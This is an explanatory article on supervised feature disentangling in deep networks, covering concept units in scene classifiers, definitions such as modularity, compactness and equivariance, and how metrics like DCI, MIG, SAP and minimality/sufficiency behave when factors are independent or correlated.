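# Supervised feature disentangling in deep networks: training chosen units to carry concepts people can name

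## What does it mean to separate factors inside a network?

Supervised disentangling trains a neural network so that chosen parts of it stand for things people can name. Someone lists properties, such as "lamp" or "curved beak", labels examples of each, and uses those labels in training to give every property its own place inside the network. A person may then be able to read the network's intermediate results, check them against the input and correct the wrong ones. Ordinary training adjusts the network until its final answers are right, without specifying what the intermediate results should represent.

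*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of open problems in building models that people can follow, uses a bedroom as an example. A network receives a photograph of a room and outputs "bedroom" because the photograph shows a bed and a lamp. The network gets from the pixels to the answer through a series of layers, each of which combines the numbers from the previous layer into a new set. One component of that set is a unit, which is a single artificial neuron or a small group of neurons that people treat as one. A unit's value for a given input is its activation, and all of a layer's activations together are the layer's representation of the photograph. A layer of 256 units describes the whole room in 256 numbers (in image networks, 256 small maps, since the network computes each unit at many positions in the picture).

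Photographs of rooms differ in whether there is a bed, what sort of lamp stands beside it, where the light falls, and the camera angle. A factor of variation is a property that differs between inputs and helped to generate them. Bengio (2013), in *Deep Learning of Representations*, says it is not obvious what should count as a factor, and suggests things that somebody could control separately, as when you switch off the lamp without moving the bed. A concept is a factor, or a judgement about the input, that people can name and label, such as "bed" or "cosy". Nuisance is variation that belongs to none of the factors of interest, so it depends on the task. Camera angle is a nuisance when sorting rooms by type but a factor of interest when steering a robot.

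A network can learn to recognize beds without any bed labels. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied a network trained on 2.4 million photographs with labels for 205 kinds of scene and none for objects. They took photographs that the network classified correctly and deleted one annotated object at a time, always the one whose removal lowered the score least, until its classification changed. The bedroom photographs still contained the bed in 87% of cases, a wall in 28% and a window in 21%. The bed therefore matters a great deal to the classification, but it is much harder to say where in the network the bed is represented.

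### One concept in many units, many concepts in one

To find out what each unit responds to, Zhou and colleagues showed online workers the 60 image regions that activated it most strongly and asked for a common theme. In a late layer of 256 units, many detected objects, but several units could detect the same kind of object. Six units detected lamps, each responding most strongly to its own type of lamp, so anyone studying how this layer represents lamps has to check at least those six. Nine units responded to people and fifteen to buildings, while 115 detected no object. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports the same pattern in a later scene classifier, where "airplane" and "head" each matched more than one unit.

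*Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) measured how widely concepts are spread across filters, the units of an image network. It mainly used AlexNet, an early image classifier, and about 1,200 labelled concepts. For each concept, it compared the best single filter with a weighted sum of all the filters in the layer. In the last convolutional layer, the weighted sum did at least as well for 88% of concepts at detecting whether the concept appeared in the image, and for 76% at outlining it. That alone is weak evidence of spreading, since a weighted sum includes the single filter as a special case and should win given enough data. The size of the improvement and the number of filters involved are stronger evidence. Even for plain colours, combinations beat single filters by up to a factor of four, and for most categories of concept, detection accuracy kept rising until the sum included about 50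 filters.

A single unit can also respond to several concepts. One AlexNet filter responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, which have something in common, but a unit from the network of Zhou and colleagues activates strongly for both dining tables and Greek-style buildings. Rudin and colleagues, who reprint this example as a warning, call such a unit impure. A reader who sees a high activation can't tell which of the two the photograph contains.

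Sharing units among concepts lets a network represent more with the same number of units. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) describes distributed representations, in which several units together represent each concept and each unit helps to represent many concepts. Ten on-off units can tell ten clusters of inputs apart if each unit stands for one cluster, but they have 1,024 patterns if they can combine freely. Fong and Vedaldi add that a layer usually has far fewer filters than a complicated scene has concepts, so at least some of the concepts have to share filters.

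In late 2026, researchers began to dispute how badly neurons mix unrelated concepts. The best-known mixed neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread it and other famous cases, and that with ordinary improvements in architecture 99–100% of the neurons in a vision model's last layer become easy to interpret. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates neurons in language models and what those neurons add to the output. One neuron promotes the word "John" in response to two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026),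 in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a language model's computation as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that researchers train to re-express a model's activations in more readable pieces.

These findings weaken the claim that ordinary units are unreadable, but they give much less support to the claim that each concept is confined to a single unit. The scene network, for example, had six lamp units, all of them readable. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

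### All the signal through one unit

Rudin and colleagues state the goal as a constraint on a unit, a concept c and a layer l:

Signal(c, unit) = Signal(c, l)

The left-hand side is what the one unit carries about the concept, and the right-hand side is what the whole layer carries. The constraint doesn't specify how to measure "signal". One natural measure is how well an observer could work out c from those activations alone. If the constraint holds for "lamp", an observer who has seen the lamp unit learns nothing more about lamps from the other 255.

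Their explanation in words is stricter than the equation, because it requires the signal to pass through that unit *only*. If two units each hold a perfect copy of the lamp information, both satisfy the equation, yet the signal has two routes. The equation also permits a lamp unit to respond to Greek temples, as long as no information about lamps is lost. Applying the "only" requirement to temples as well as lamps rules this out, but the lamp unit may still hold information about concepts that aren't on the list.

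Rudin and colleagues say that accurate concept predictions do not show that a network has separated the concepts. In an invented example, a layer has a bed unit and a lamp unit, and any value above 0.5 is read as "present". When a room has a bed, the bed unit takes the value 0.90 if there is no lamp and 0.95 if there is one. Every bed prediction is correct, but the next layer can recover the presence of the lamp from the second decimal place of the bed unit. A person who sets the lamp unit to zero, meaning "there is no lamp here", therefore leaves the lamp signal in the bed unit intact.

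They also object to building a separate classifier for each concept. The network may need only a lamp's light, not its body, in which case detecting the whole lamp would be wasted effort and could lower accuracy. They ask instead that whatever information the network *uses* about lamps go along one path. This is sensible, though it makes the label less precise, since a path labeled "lamp" might carry only the glow.

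Beds and lamps also tend to appear in the same rooms. Even a perfect lamp unit therefore carries some information about beds, so the constraint, read literally, cannot hold exclusively for both concepts at once. Any workable version must specify how to handle the information the two concepts share.

### From invariance to labelled layers

In 2012, Bengio and colleagues contrasted disentangling with a more established aim, invariance. An invariant feature stays the same when something irrelevant changes. A bedroom classifier that is invariant to the colour of the light discards that colour, so its features can't later be used to judge whether the room looks warm. A disentangled representation keeps the colour and stores it separately from the bed. Bengio and colleagues argued for keeping such information because it is hard to know in advance which factors will matter, and because one set of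 features often serves several tasks. They advised disentangling as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as is practical.

In Bengio's later working description, a representation disentangles the factors if a simple transformation of it, such as a linear one, can predict them, ideally from only a few of its elements. This is looser than requiring one unit per concept, since a factor can occupy several units. Bengio also pointed to an early sign that training without labels begins to separate factors. In a model of Amazon customer reviews, some hidden units specialised in the type of product and others in whether the reviewer liked it, though the separation was never perfect.

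An early example of separating factors with labels comes from face recognition. The same person photographed from the front and from the side produces very different pixels, because the pixels depend on both identity and pose. Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning Multi-View Representation for Face Recognition*, built a network with one set of neurons for identity and another for viewpoint. They trained it on pairs of photographs of the same person, with the first as input, the second as the target output, and a label for the second photograph's viewpoint. Any input could be paired with any target viewpoint, so the input did not reveal the viewpoint of the output. That information had to come from about ten viewpoint neurons, whose values the network drew at random and training tied to the labels. The identity neurons had to supply what the two photographs shared, and the input's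 pose was of no use for this. In the paper's examples, identity features stay similar when the same person turns, and viewpoint features stay similar across different people. However, the method separates two groups of neurons without assigning named concepts to anything within the identity group.

Around 2018 to 2020 researchers moved from one such pair of factors to lists of concepts of their own choosing. Concept bottleneck models, which first predict labelled concepts and then predict the answer from them, belong to this wave. So does *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), whose method treats a layer's units as the axes of a space. Whitening makes the axes uncorrelated and puts them on a common scale. Rotating a whitened space leaves it whitened, so the method is free to choose the rotation that points one axis at examples of "bed", another at examples of "lamp",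 and so on. Rudin and colleagues judge the resulting axes purer than those of a standard network, with no loss of accuracy. (Some of them also wrote the whitening paper.)

In the supervised disentangling described so far, a person chooses which concepts to separate and provides examples. Unsupervised disentangling uses the same constraint, but the method must also find the concepts. It is the only option when nobody knows them yet. In materials science, for example, Rudin and colleagues note that most of the geometric patterns that determine a material's behaviour have no names. Unsupervised methods are also attractive when there are too many concepts to label, or when annotators have labelled only the objects needed for an earlier task and left out lighting and style. Many of these methods rely on factors being statistically independent. Their survey suggests this may be one reason the methods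 had worked on faces and single objects but not on whole rooms, where objects such as beds and lamps tend to appear together. It is also hard to check whether a method has found the true concepts when nobody knows what they are.

### Four difficulties

Rudin and colleagues listed four problems that remained open in supervised disentanglement in 2021. The first concerns a single layer. Concept whitening could separate a few chosen concepts, but whatever they did not cover fell to a group of unconstrained units, which stayed as opaque as before. Extending the list of concepts to cover the whole layer is demanding because training has to load examples of every concept. A layer of 500 units would need 500 sets of examples.

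Separating concepts in all layers at once is harder still, because networks build complex concepts out of simple ones. Early layers represent colours and textures, and later layers represent objects and weather. A unit for "weather outside" in an early layer would have few of the features it needs. Someone therefore has to know which concepts belong at which depth, but nobody can write out that hierarchy by hand for thousands of concepts. In a network that predicts arthritis from X-rays, for example, doctors might want the shape of a joint in an earlier layer and bone spurs in a later one, but the methods of the time put both in the same layer.

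Someone then has to choose the concepts. Medical projects mostly used whatever clinical attributes their datasets already included. In one skin-lesion dataset, those attributes may not have included the concept that the network used to recognise malignancy. Quantities such as a patient's age or tumour size are also a problem, because the methods treated concepts as present or absent, so a person had to pick the cut-off.

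The last step turns concepts into an answer. Even if every unit in a layer is perfectly named, we can't explain a prediction if an opaque network then combines the units. Many designs used a linear layer, a weighted sum that anyone can read. But a weighted sum may be too simple for the task, and Rudin and colleagues cite experiments in which correcting a concept by hand worked less well with a linear final step than with a nonlinear one. They suggest trying neural additive models, which learn a separate curve for each concept and add up the results, or decision trees in a form that a network can train.

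## What is a disentangled factor when factors vary independently?

Most definitions of disentangling start from an easier case in which factors vary independently, so knowing one tells you nothing about another. They set aside factors that occur together, such as beds and lamps. Researchers usually create the independent case artificially, with a graphics program that draws thousands of simple pictures and picks the shape, colour and position of the object in each one at random. They then know the true factors behind every picture and can compare them with a layer's activations. Even for this easier case, researchers have several definitions, and a layer can fully satisfy one but fail another.

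### One factor per unit, or one unit per factor

People often describe disentangling as a one-to-one match between units and factors. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) distinguishes two readings of this description. Some researchers mean that each unit changes with only one factor, a view the paper traces to the review by Bengio and colleagues. Others mean that each factor changes only one unit.

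Suppose a set of drawings shows either a square or a circle, in red or in blue, and a layer has two units. The first unit is 0 for a red square, 1 for a blue square, 2 for a red circle and 3 for a blue circle, and the second is always 0. Changing either the shape or the colour changes only the first unit, so each factor affects just one unit. But that unit changes with both factors, so neither "shape" nor "colour" would be a correct name for it.

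The opposite happens when a layer records which way an object is facing by storing the sine of the angle in one unit and the cosine in another. Each unit changes with only one factor, the angle, but turning the object changes both units. The six lamp units in Zhou and colleagues' scene network were roughly like this.

*Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2020) reviews about a dozen measures. Those that test for one factor per unit mostly work by holding a factor fixed. In the Z-min Variance test, or FactorVAE score, you fix one factor (say, the shape is always a circle), let everything else vary, and find the unit whose activation varies least relative to its usual spread. If the layer has a shape unit, it should be that one. After many rounds with different factors fixed, a simple classifier predicts the fixed factor from which unit varied least, and its accuracy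 is the score. The sine-and-cosine layer gets a perfect score. The layer that packs shape and colour into one unit does no better than chance, because that unit varies least whichever factor you fix (leaving aside the unit that never changes).

The strict definition is still in use. In *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks*, Plachouras, Guinot and colleagues (2025) state it as two conditions: each unit is independent of all the others, and each is fully informative about its own factor. They add that this definition often applies only to toy datasets with predefined factors.

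### Modularity, compactness and explicitness

In 2018 two pairs of researchers independently proposed scoring three properties separately instead of looking for a single definition. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, call them modularity, compactness and explicitness. A layer is modular if each unit carries information about at most one factor. It is compact if each factor occupies only one unit, or a few. It is explicit if a simple calculation, such as a weighted sum, recovers the factors from the layer. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, call these properties disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, respectively. Ridgeway and Mozer's names are less confusing, because "disentanglement" is also the name for the whole aim.

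In these terms, the equation of Rudin and colleagues mainly requires compactness, and the requirement that the lamp unit not respond to Greek temples is one of modularity.

Eastwood and Williams also supplied the most widely used measure, DCI, named after the initials of their terms for the properties. To compute it, you train a separate predictor for each factor on the activations of the whole layer, then measure how much each predictor relies on each unit. If the predictor is a lasso, a linear model that pushes unneeded weights to zero, a unit's importance is the size of its weight. If it is a random forest, which averages many decision trees, a unit's importance is the share of the trees' splits that use it. The importances form a table with a row for each unit and a column for each factor. The table has one large number in each row if the layer is modular, and one in each column if it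 is compact.

To turn "one large number" into a score, DCI uses entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −Σ p log p

With logarithms to base 2, entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and an outcome that is sure to happen has 0. DCI rescales each row of importances to add up to 1, treats the results as probabilities, and subtracts their entropy from 1. Suppose there are two factors, and a unit has an importance of 0.8 for shape and 0.2 for colour. The entropy is 0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322 = 0.722, so the unit's modularity is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278. This is a low score for a unit that is mostly about shape, and even a split of 0.9 to 0.1 scores only 0.53.

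The base of the logarithm is the number of factors, which keeps the score between 0 and 1 but makes modularity scores hard to compare across datasets with different numbers of factors. If the researchers had listed five factors instead of two, and the same unit had no importance for the extra three, its entropy to base 5 would be 0.311 and its modularity 0.689. The score for the whole layer is an average over units, weighted by each unit's share of the total importance, so a unit that predicts nothing has little effect on it.

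Compactness uses the same formula on the columns, with the number of units as the logarithm's base. A factor that depends equally on two of eight units scores 1 − log₈ 2 = 0.67, and one that depends equally on four of them scores 0.33.

Explicitness measures how accurately the predictors recover the factors. Eastwood and Williams use the prediction error. Ridgeway and Mozer train a linear classifier for each value of each factor, and record how often it ranks a random example with that value above a random example without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the unit that packs shape and colour into the values 0 to 3, circles (2 and 3) always lie above squares (0 and 1), so shape scores 1. Blue drawings have the values 1 and 3 and red ones 0 and 2, so blue outranks red in only three of the four pairings. Colour therefore scores 0.75, because a linear classifier can't extract all the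 information about colour that the unit holds.

The choice of predictor can substantially change a model's scores and its rank. Eastwood and Williams rendered 200,000 pictures of a teapot with five independent factors: two viewing angles and the amounts of red, green and blue. They then compared four methods that learn representations without labels, each with ten units. A variational autoencoder, which learns to compress pictures and rebuild them, scored 0.67 for modularity with the lasso and 0.86 with the random forest. The image generator InfoGAN was the most explicit of the four with the lasso, with an error of 0.23 against 0.35 for the next best. With the forest, its error was 0.13, which put it third, behind two methods with errors of about 0.1.

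Ridgeway and Mozer think the definition should not include compactness. If you store a direction as a single number from 0 to 360, then 359 degrees and 1 degree end up at opposite ends of the scale, though they are almost the same direction. Storing the angle's sine and cosine instead keeps them close together. They also argue that a network trained to be compact has fewer acceptable solutions and may get stuck at a poor one. Carbonneau and colleagues agree, and add that many useful factors aren't single quantities. A light source, for example, has a position, a direction, a colour, a size and an intensity.

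I think part of this dispute is about what to call a unit.

If a small group of neurons can count as one unit, the sine and cosine form a single unit for direction, and the layer is compact after all. Compactness then rules out concepts spread across neurons that nobody has grouped together. That still matters to someone who wants to correct a concept by hand, because they need to know every place where it is stored.

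### Measures built on a gap

The best-known measures for one unit per factor use mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the entropy of another. For a factor v and a unit z,

I(v; z) = H(v) − H(v | z)

where H(v | z) is the entropy that v still has once you know z. As *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) notes, mutual information is zero exactly when the two are independent.

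A factor can share a lot of information with several units at once, so a high value for one unit doesn't show that the factor lives only there. The mutual information gap (MIG), from *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), therefore compares the two units that share the most information with the factor:

MIG = [I(v; best unit) − I(v; next best unit)] / H(v)

Dividing by H(v) puts factors with few and many values on the same scale, and the final score is the average over factors. For example, if squares and circles are equally common, shape has an entropy of 1 bit. If shape shares 0.9 bits with its best unit and 0.4 bits with the next, the gap is (0.9 − 0.4) / 1 = 0.5. If mistaking a square for a circle is as common as the reverse, someone who guesses the shape from the best unit is wrong about 1% of the time, compared with about 15% for the next best unit.

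The SAP score (for Separated Attribute Predictability), from *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (2017), has the same structure but replaces mutual information with prediction. For each factor, it measures how much of the variation a straight-line fit to each single unit explains, then subtracts the second-best unit's result from the best. According to the paper, a low score does not rule out good disentangling, since two units may both vary with one factor and no others. The paper suggests grouping such units before computing the score.

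Neither gap shows whether a unit also holds other factors. In the layer that packs shape and colour into one unit, each factor shares 1 bit with that unit and nothing with the dead one, so MIG is a perfect 1, even though the layer's DCI modularity is 0. In experiments on a simple dataset of reaching movements, *FAVAE* (2019) had to exclude cases where all the factors gathered in one unit and MIG became large.

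Ridgeway and Mozer's own modularity score also uses mutual information, but is computed for each unit. It sums the squares of the unit's mutual information with every factor except the one where it is highest, divides by the square of that highest value and by the number of other factors, and subtracts the result from 1. With only two factors, a unit that shares 0.8 bits with shape and 0.2 bits with colour scores 1 − 0.04/0.64 = 0.94. Importances and bits are different quantities, but the same four-to-one split gives 0.28 in DCI and 0.94 here, under the same name. Squaring makes small amounts of information about other factors count for very little. *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* (2019) calls both scores ad hoc and notes that they are undefined when there is only one factor.

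### Factors as transformations of the world

All of these measures need a list of factors, but none helps decide what belongs on it. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) tried to fill this gap with an idea from physics in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*. They start from transformations that change one aspect of the world and leave the rest unchanged.

The paper's example is a grid with a single object on it. The object can step left, right, up or down, and its colour can move in steps around a colour wheel. If the object steps off one edge of the grid, it reappears at the opposite edge. These changes and all their combinations form a group, which is a set of transformations where doing one after another always gives a member of the set, doing nothing is a member, and every member has another that undoes it. For example, a step to the right undoes a step to the left,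 and on a wheel of six colours, six steps forward are the same as doing nothing.

The horizontal moves, the vertical moves and the colour changes each form a smaller group, called a subgroup. The whole group splits into these three because every change to this world combines one horizontal move, one vertical move and one colour change, and their order doesn't matter. A representation is disentangled with respect to this split if it divides into three parts and each subgroup changes only its own part.

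The changes inside the network also have to mirror those in the world. If w is a state of the world, f(w) its representation and g a transformation, the condition is

g · f(w) = f(g · w)

A representation is equivariant if moving the object and then computing the representation gives the same result as computing the representation first and then applying the corresponding change to it. *Learning Disentangled Representations in the Imaging Domain* (Liu, Sanchez and colleagues, 2022) gives a medical example in which the box that a detector draws around a tumour in a brain scan should move when the tumour's position changes. Invariance is the special case in which the output doesn't change at all.

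Higgins and colleagues constructed a representation that satisfies the definition exactly. They placed each factor on a circle, so a horizontal step on a grid N squares wide turns the first circle by 360/N degrees and leaves the other two still. Each circle takes two numbers, so the representation has six. The definition allows a part to have any number of neurons, which matches Ridgeway and Mozer's position on compactness. Higgins and colleagues also trained an existing unsupervised model on pictures of the grid. Its units approximately followed position and colour, but it did not capture the grid's wrap-around, so it placed the first and last columns far apart.

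The definition also allows the parts to lie at an angle to the individual neurons. If you rotate a perfectly modular layer, every neuron becomes a mixture of factors and the layer's DCI score gets worse, but the separate parts still exist as directions in the layer. Carbonneau and colleagues consider the lower score a fault in the measures. For supervised disentangling, however, the lower score is arguably correct, because naming units requires the factors to line up with them.

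Some factors that seem separate aren't, such as rotations about the three axes in space. Turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then 90 degrees about another gives a different result if you swap the order. The group of rotations therefore doesn't split into three independent groups, one for each axis, and a layer has to represent all rotations in one part. It can still represent colour in a separate part.

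The main objection is that the split is not unique, as Higgins and colleagues acknowledge. You could treat all changes of position as one subgroup, and a representation with one part for position and one for colour would then be disentangled, though it may count as entangled under the three-way split. That is fairly harmless, and can even be useful if a task doesn't need the finer detail. It is also possible to split things too finely: a wheel of six colours divides into a cycle of two and a cycle of three, neither of which means much to a person. (The paper's own example is a cycle of four, but a cycle of four does not divide into two independent cycles.)

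Other splits mix factors that people would keep apart. Suppose the grid is as many squares wide as there are colours. One subgroup could consist of moves in which the object steps right and changes colour at the same time, and the other of colour changes alone. Together they still produce every combination of horizontal position and colour, and they don't interfere with each other. A representation that satisfies the definition for this split has one part for horizontal position and another for *colour minus position*. Mathematically, this is no worse than having separate parts for position and colour.

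Higgins and colleagues reply that the world has a natural split, and that an agent could discover it by acting and seeing what stays the same. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) argues that this interaction is necessary. Supervised disentangling is simpler because a person chooses the split by naming the concepts. The definition suits some of these concepts better than others. Switching a lamp on and off forms a group with two members, but it is hard to say which transformation of a room corresponds to "cosy".

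The 2018 paper is purely theoretical and offers no score. *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) addressed how to measure a stricter version of disentanglement, in which every transformation acts on its part of the representation as a matrix.

### How far the measures agree

The measures often rank the same models differently, which suggests that they don't all approximate the same thing. Carbonneau and colleagues trained one type of unsupervised model with 36 different settings on each of two datasets, pictures of cars and of toys, and ranked the results by each measure. The rankings often agreed only weakly, and some pairs of measures ranked the models in roughly opposite orders. Two people tuning the same model could therefore pick different settings even if they used measures meant for the same property. Carbonneau and colleagues also cite an earlier large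 comparison, in which five of six measures agreed on a dataset of simple shapes but agreed only mildly on more realistic datasets.

Rankings can't show which measure is right, because nobody knows how disentangled a trained model really is. Carbonneau and colleagues therefore also wrote down representations by hand whose properties they knew. Three of these were perfectly modular but stored each factor in more than one unit:

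| Measure | Angle as sine and cosine | Two copies of each factor | Four copies of each factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-min Variance | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DCI modularity (forest) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DCI compactness (forest) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| DCI compactness (lasso) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| SAP | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MIG | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The forest's compactness scores are close to the 0.67 and 0.33 that the formula gives for two and four units out of eight. The lasso misses the copies because it keeps one and sets the weights of the others to zero. MIG doesn't distinguish two copies from four because it uses only the top two units. SAP gives the angle 0.6 only because it fits straight lines. A line through the sine explains about 61% of the variation in the angle and a line through the cosine explains none, so one unit appears to encode the angle much better than the other.

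In another test, they gradually blended eight factors until each unit was an even mixture of two. Z-diff, a relative of Z-min Variance that compares pairs of pictures, still gave a perfect score, because its classifier only has to recognise the pattern each factor leaves across two units. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) reports the same for both of these tests, while MIG and SAP dropped to 0 under partial mixing. DCI is better at showing degrees of mixing. Its formula gives a modularity of 0.67 to a unit whose importance is split evenly between two of eight factors, and 0 only if the split is even among all eight.

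Adding noise to a perfectly separated layer should lower explicitness but not modularity or compactness, since each unit still carries only its own factor. But the 2024 paper found that MIG, SAP, and Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score all fell to 0. DCI with a lasso instead scores noise too high. Carbonneau and colleagues applied it to pure noise and got modularity and compactness scores above 0.3.

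Estimating mutual information also usually means sorting activations into bins, and the estimate depends on the number of bins. *Disentangling Learning Representations with Density Estimation* (2023), for example, uses 50 bins for one dataset and 20 for another.

Carbonneau and colleagues recommend DCI with a random forest as the best all-round choice, and advise reporting each property and each factor separately. Later work suggests more caution. *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) lists three constructed representations that fail its logical definition of modularity but score a perfect 1.00 on both MIG and DCI's modularity measure.

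Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested measures of disentanglement against a definition from identifiability theory, which studies when a model is guaranteed to recover the true factors. Under the strict form of this definition, a layer succeeds if it contains the true factors, though they may be in a different order and each may be rescaled separately. Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, also study a weaker form, in which some factors stay mixed. A common score in this field is the mean correlation coefficient, which pairs each factor with one unit and averages the correlations.

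This score was 1.0 for a layer that had kept only one of ten factors, because the score includes only the pairs of units and factors that can be made. It was 0.83 for noise when there were half as many units as examples, since with so many units some will match a factor by chance. Tests on language models often have even more units per example, because a layer may have 4,096 units and researchers often test it on a few hundred examples. Joshi and colleagues advise reporting the score of a random representation alongside that of the real one.

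DCI's modularity score was also unreliable for large layers. For a layer that mixed all its factors, the score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 units per factor to about 0.80 with ten. This is worrying for deep networks, which usually have many more units than labelled factors. The paper is inconsistent about how DCI responds to missing factors. Its summary reports a perfect score with nine of ten lost, but its detailed results describe a steady decline. None of the measures passed all four of the paper's tests.

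Almudévar and Ortega object that the three-part definition does not cover nuisance variation and assumes that factors are independent, which is rarely true of real data. A score reflects only the listed factors, so a lamp unit that also responds to camera angle can have perfect modularity, compactness and explicitness if camera angle is not listed.

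## What changes when factors are correlated and a person must understand them?

Almudévar and Ortega illustrate correlated factors with photographs of fruit. A banana-shaped fruit is usually yellow, sometimes green and rarely red, and a yellow fruit may well be a banana or a lemon but is very unlikely to be a strawberry. A unit that responds only to shape therefore also carries information about colour, just as a perfect lamp unit carries information about beds.

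When shape and colour are correlated, a unit that carries only shape also shares information with colour. Suppose half the photographs show a banana and half a strawberry. Nine in ten bananas are yellow and the rest are red, while nine in ten strawberries are red and the rest are yellow. Before you know the shape, yellow and red are equally likely, so colour has an entropy of 1 bit. Once you know the shape, the odds are nine to one and the entropy falls to 0.469 bits. A unit that is 1 for bananas and 0 for strawberries therefore shares 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits with colour. All of this shared information comes through shape, so if you already know the fruit is a banana, looking at the unit won't help you guess its colour.

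Measures designed for independent factors penalise those 0.531 bits. The unit's modularity is 1 − 0.531² = 0.72 by Ridgeway and Mozer's formula. If the layer also has a perfect colour unit, that unit shares 0.531 bits with shape, so the mutual information gap for shape is only 0.47. Both units would score a perfect 1 on photographs in which shape and colour were independent.

In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) used the best-known disentangling methods to train 4,260 models on data in which some factors were deliberately correlated. The models learned these correlations, and their representations reflected them.

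### Minimal and sufficient units

Almudévar and Ortega's solution is to ask what a unit reveals *once you know its factor*. Let X be the input, Y the factor and Z the unit. The unit is minimal if

I(Z; X | Y) = 0

and sufficient if

I(Y; X | Z) = 0

The first equation requires that, once you know the shape, the unit shares no further information with the photograph. The second requires that, once you know the unit's value, the photograph gives no further information about the shape. (The paper also writes sufficiency as I(Z; X) = I(Y; X), apparently a slip for the I(Z; Y) = I(X; Y) it uses elsewhere.) The perfect shape unit satisfies both equations. A unit that also records which side the shadow falls on is not minimal, and one that misses some bananas is not sufficient.

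Both terms come from the information bottleneck, a framework from 1999 that describes the trade-off between compressing an input and keeping what a task needs. Almudévar and Ortega apply it to each factor separately, and derive the two conditions from four properties that a shape unit should have:

| Property | Condition | Meaning for the shape unit |
|---|---|---|
| Factors-invariance | I(Z; other factors \| Y) = 0 | Given the shape, it reveals nothing about colour or size |
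| Nuisances-invariance | I(Z; nuisances \| Y) = 0 | Given the shape, it reveals nothing about shadows or background |
| Representations-invariance | I(Y; other units \| Z) = 0 | Given this unit, the other units add nothing about shape |
| Explicitness | I(Y; X \| whole layer) = 0 | The layer has lost no information about shape |

Factors-invariance replaces modularity, and representations-invariance replaces compactness. Explicitness here requires only that the information be present, while Ridgeway and Mozer's version also requires that a simple calculation can extract it.

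Two theorems connect the properties to the definitions. One states that a unit is sufficient exactly when it has representations-invariance and the layer is explicit. You can see why by splitting up what the unit is missing:

I(Y; X | Z) = I(Y; other units | Z) + I(Y; X | whole layer)

Any further information the photograph could give about shape is either in the layer's other units or missing from the layer. Neither amount can be negative, so the total is zero only if both amounts are zero.

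The other theorem states that a minimal unit has both factors-invariance and nuisances-invariance. Once you know the shape, a minimal unit gives you no further information about the photograph. Since all its information comes from the photograph, it can't give you any more about the colour or the shadows either. But a unit can have both invariances without being minimal. Suppose that half the fruit are large and half the photographs are lit from the left, independently of each other and everything else. A unit records the shape, but adds a small amount if the fruit is large and lit from the left, or small and lit from the right. Given the shape, neither the size alone nor the lighting alone helps you predict the unit's value, so the unit is invariant to both. Yet it carries one bit of information unrelated to shape. The paper later describes the four properties as equivalent to minimality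 and sufficiency, which is more than it proves, though it also gives such joint effects as a reason for testing minimality directly. A more practical reason is that datasets seldom have labels for nuisances.

To turn the definitions into scores between 0 and 1, Almudévar and Ortega divide the information that the unit and factor share by the total information in one or the other:

minimality = I(Z; Y) / I(Z; X)

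sufficiency = I(Z; Y) / I(Y; X)

If the network computes the unit without randomness, I(Z; X) equals the unit's entropy. For example, a unit that packs shape and colour into four values has an entropy of 2 bits when the two are independent, and its minimality for shape is 0.5. When shape and colour match 90% of the time, the entropy falls to 1.469 bits and the minimality rises to 0.68. Almudévar and Ortega want this rise, because much of what the unit reveals about colour now follows from the shape. But the same network can therefore score better just because shape and colour are more correlated in the test photographs.

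### How the new scores perform

Almudévar and Ortega first tested the scores on hand-written representations with four factors of five values each. They varied how strongly the factors depended on each other and how much the units mixed them. Every perfectly separated representation got perfect minimality and sufficiency scores. Under the strongest dependence, Z-min Variance, MIG, SAP, and Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity never reached their maximum. DCI's modularity and compactness barely changed as dependence varied.

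At the strongest setting, the four factors are exact copies of one another, so any mixture of them is the same as any one of them, and a unit can't hold the wrong factor. This makes the test less demanding than it looks. The results between the two extremes are more informative.

Another test added nuisance variation to units for independent factors. This lowered only minimality. Sufficiency stayed the same, as it should, because the units had lost no information about their factors.

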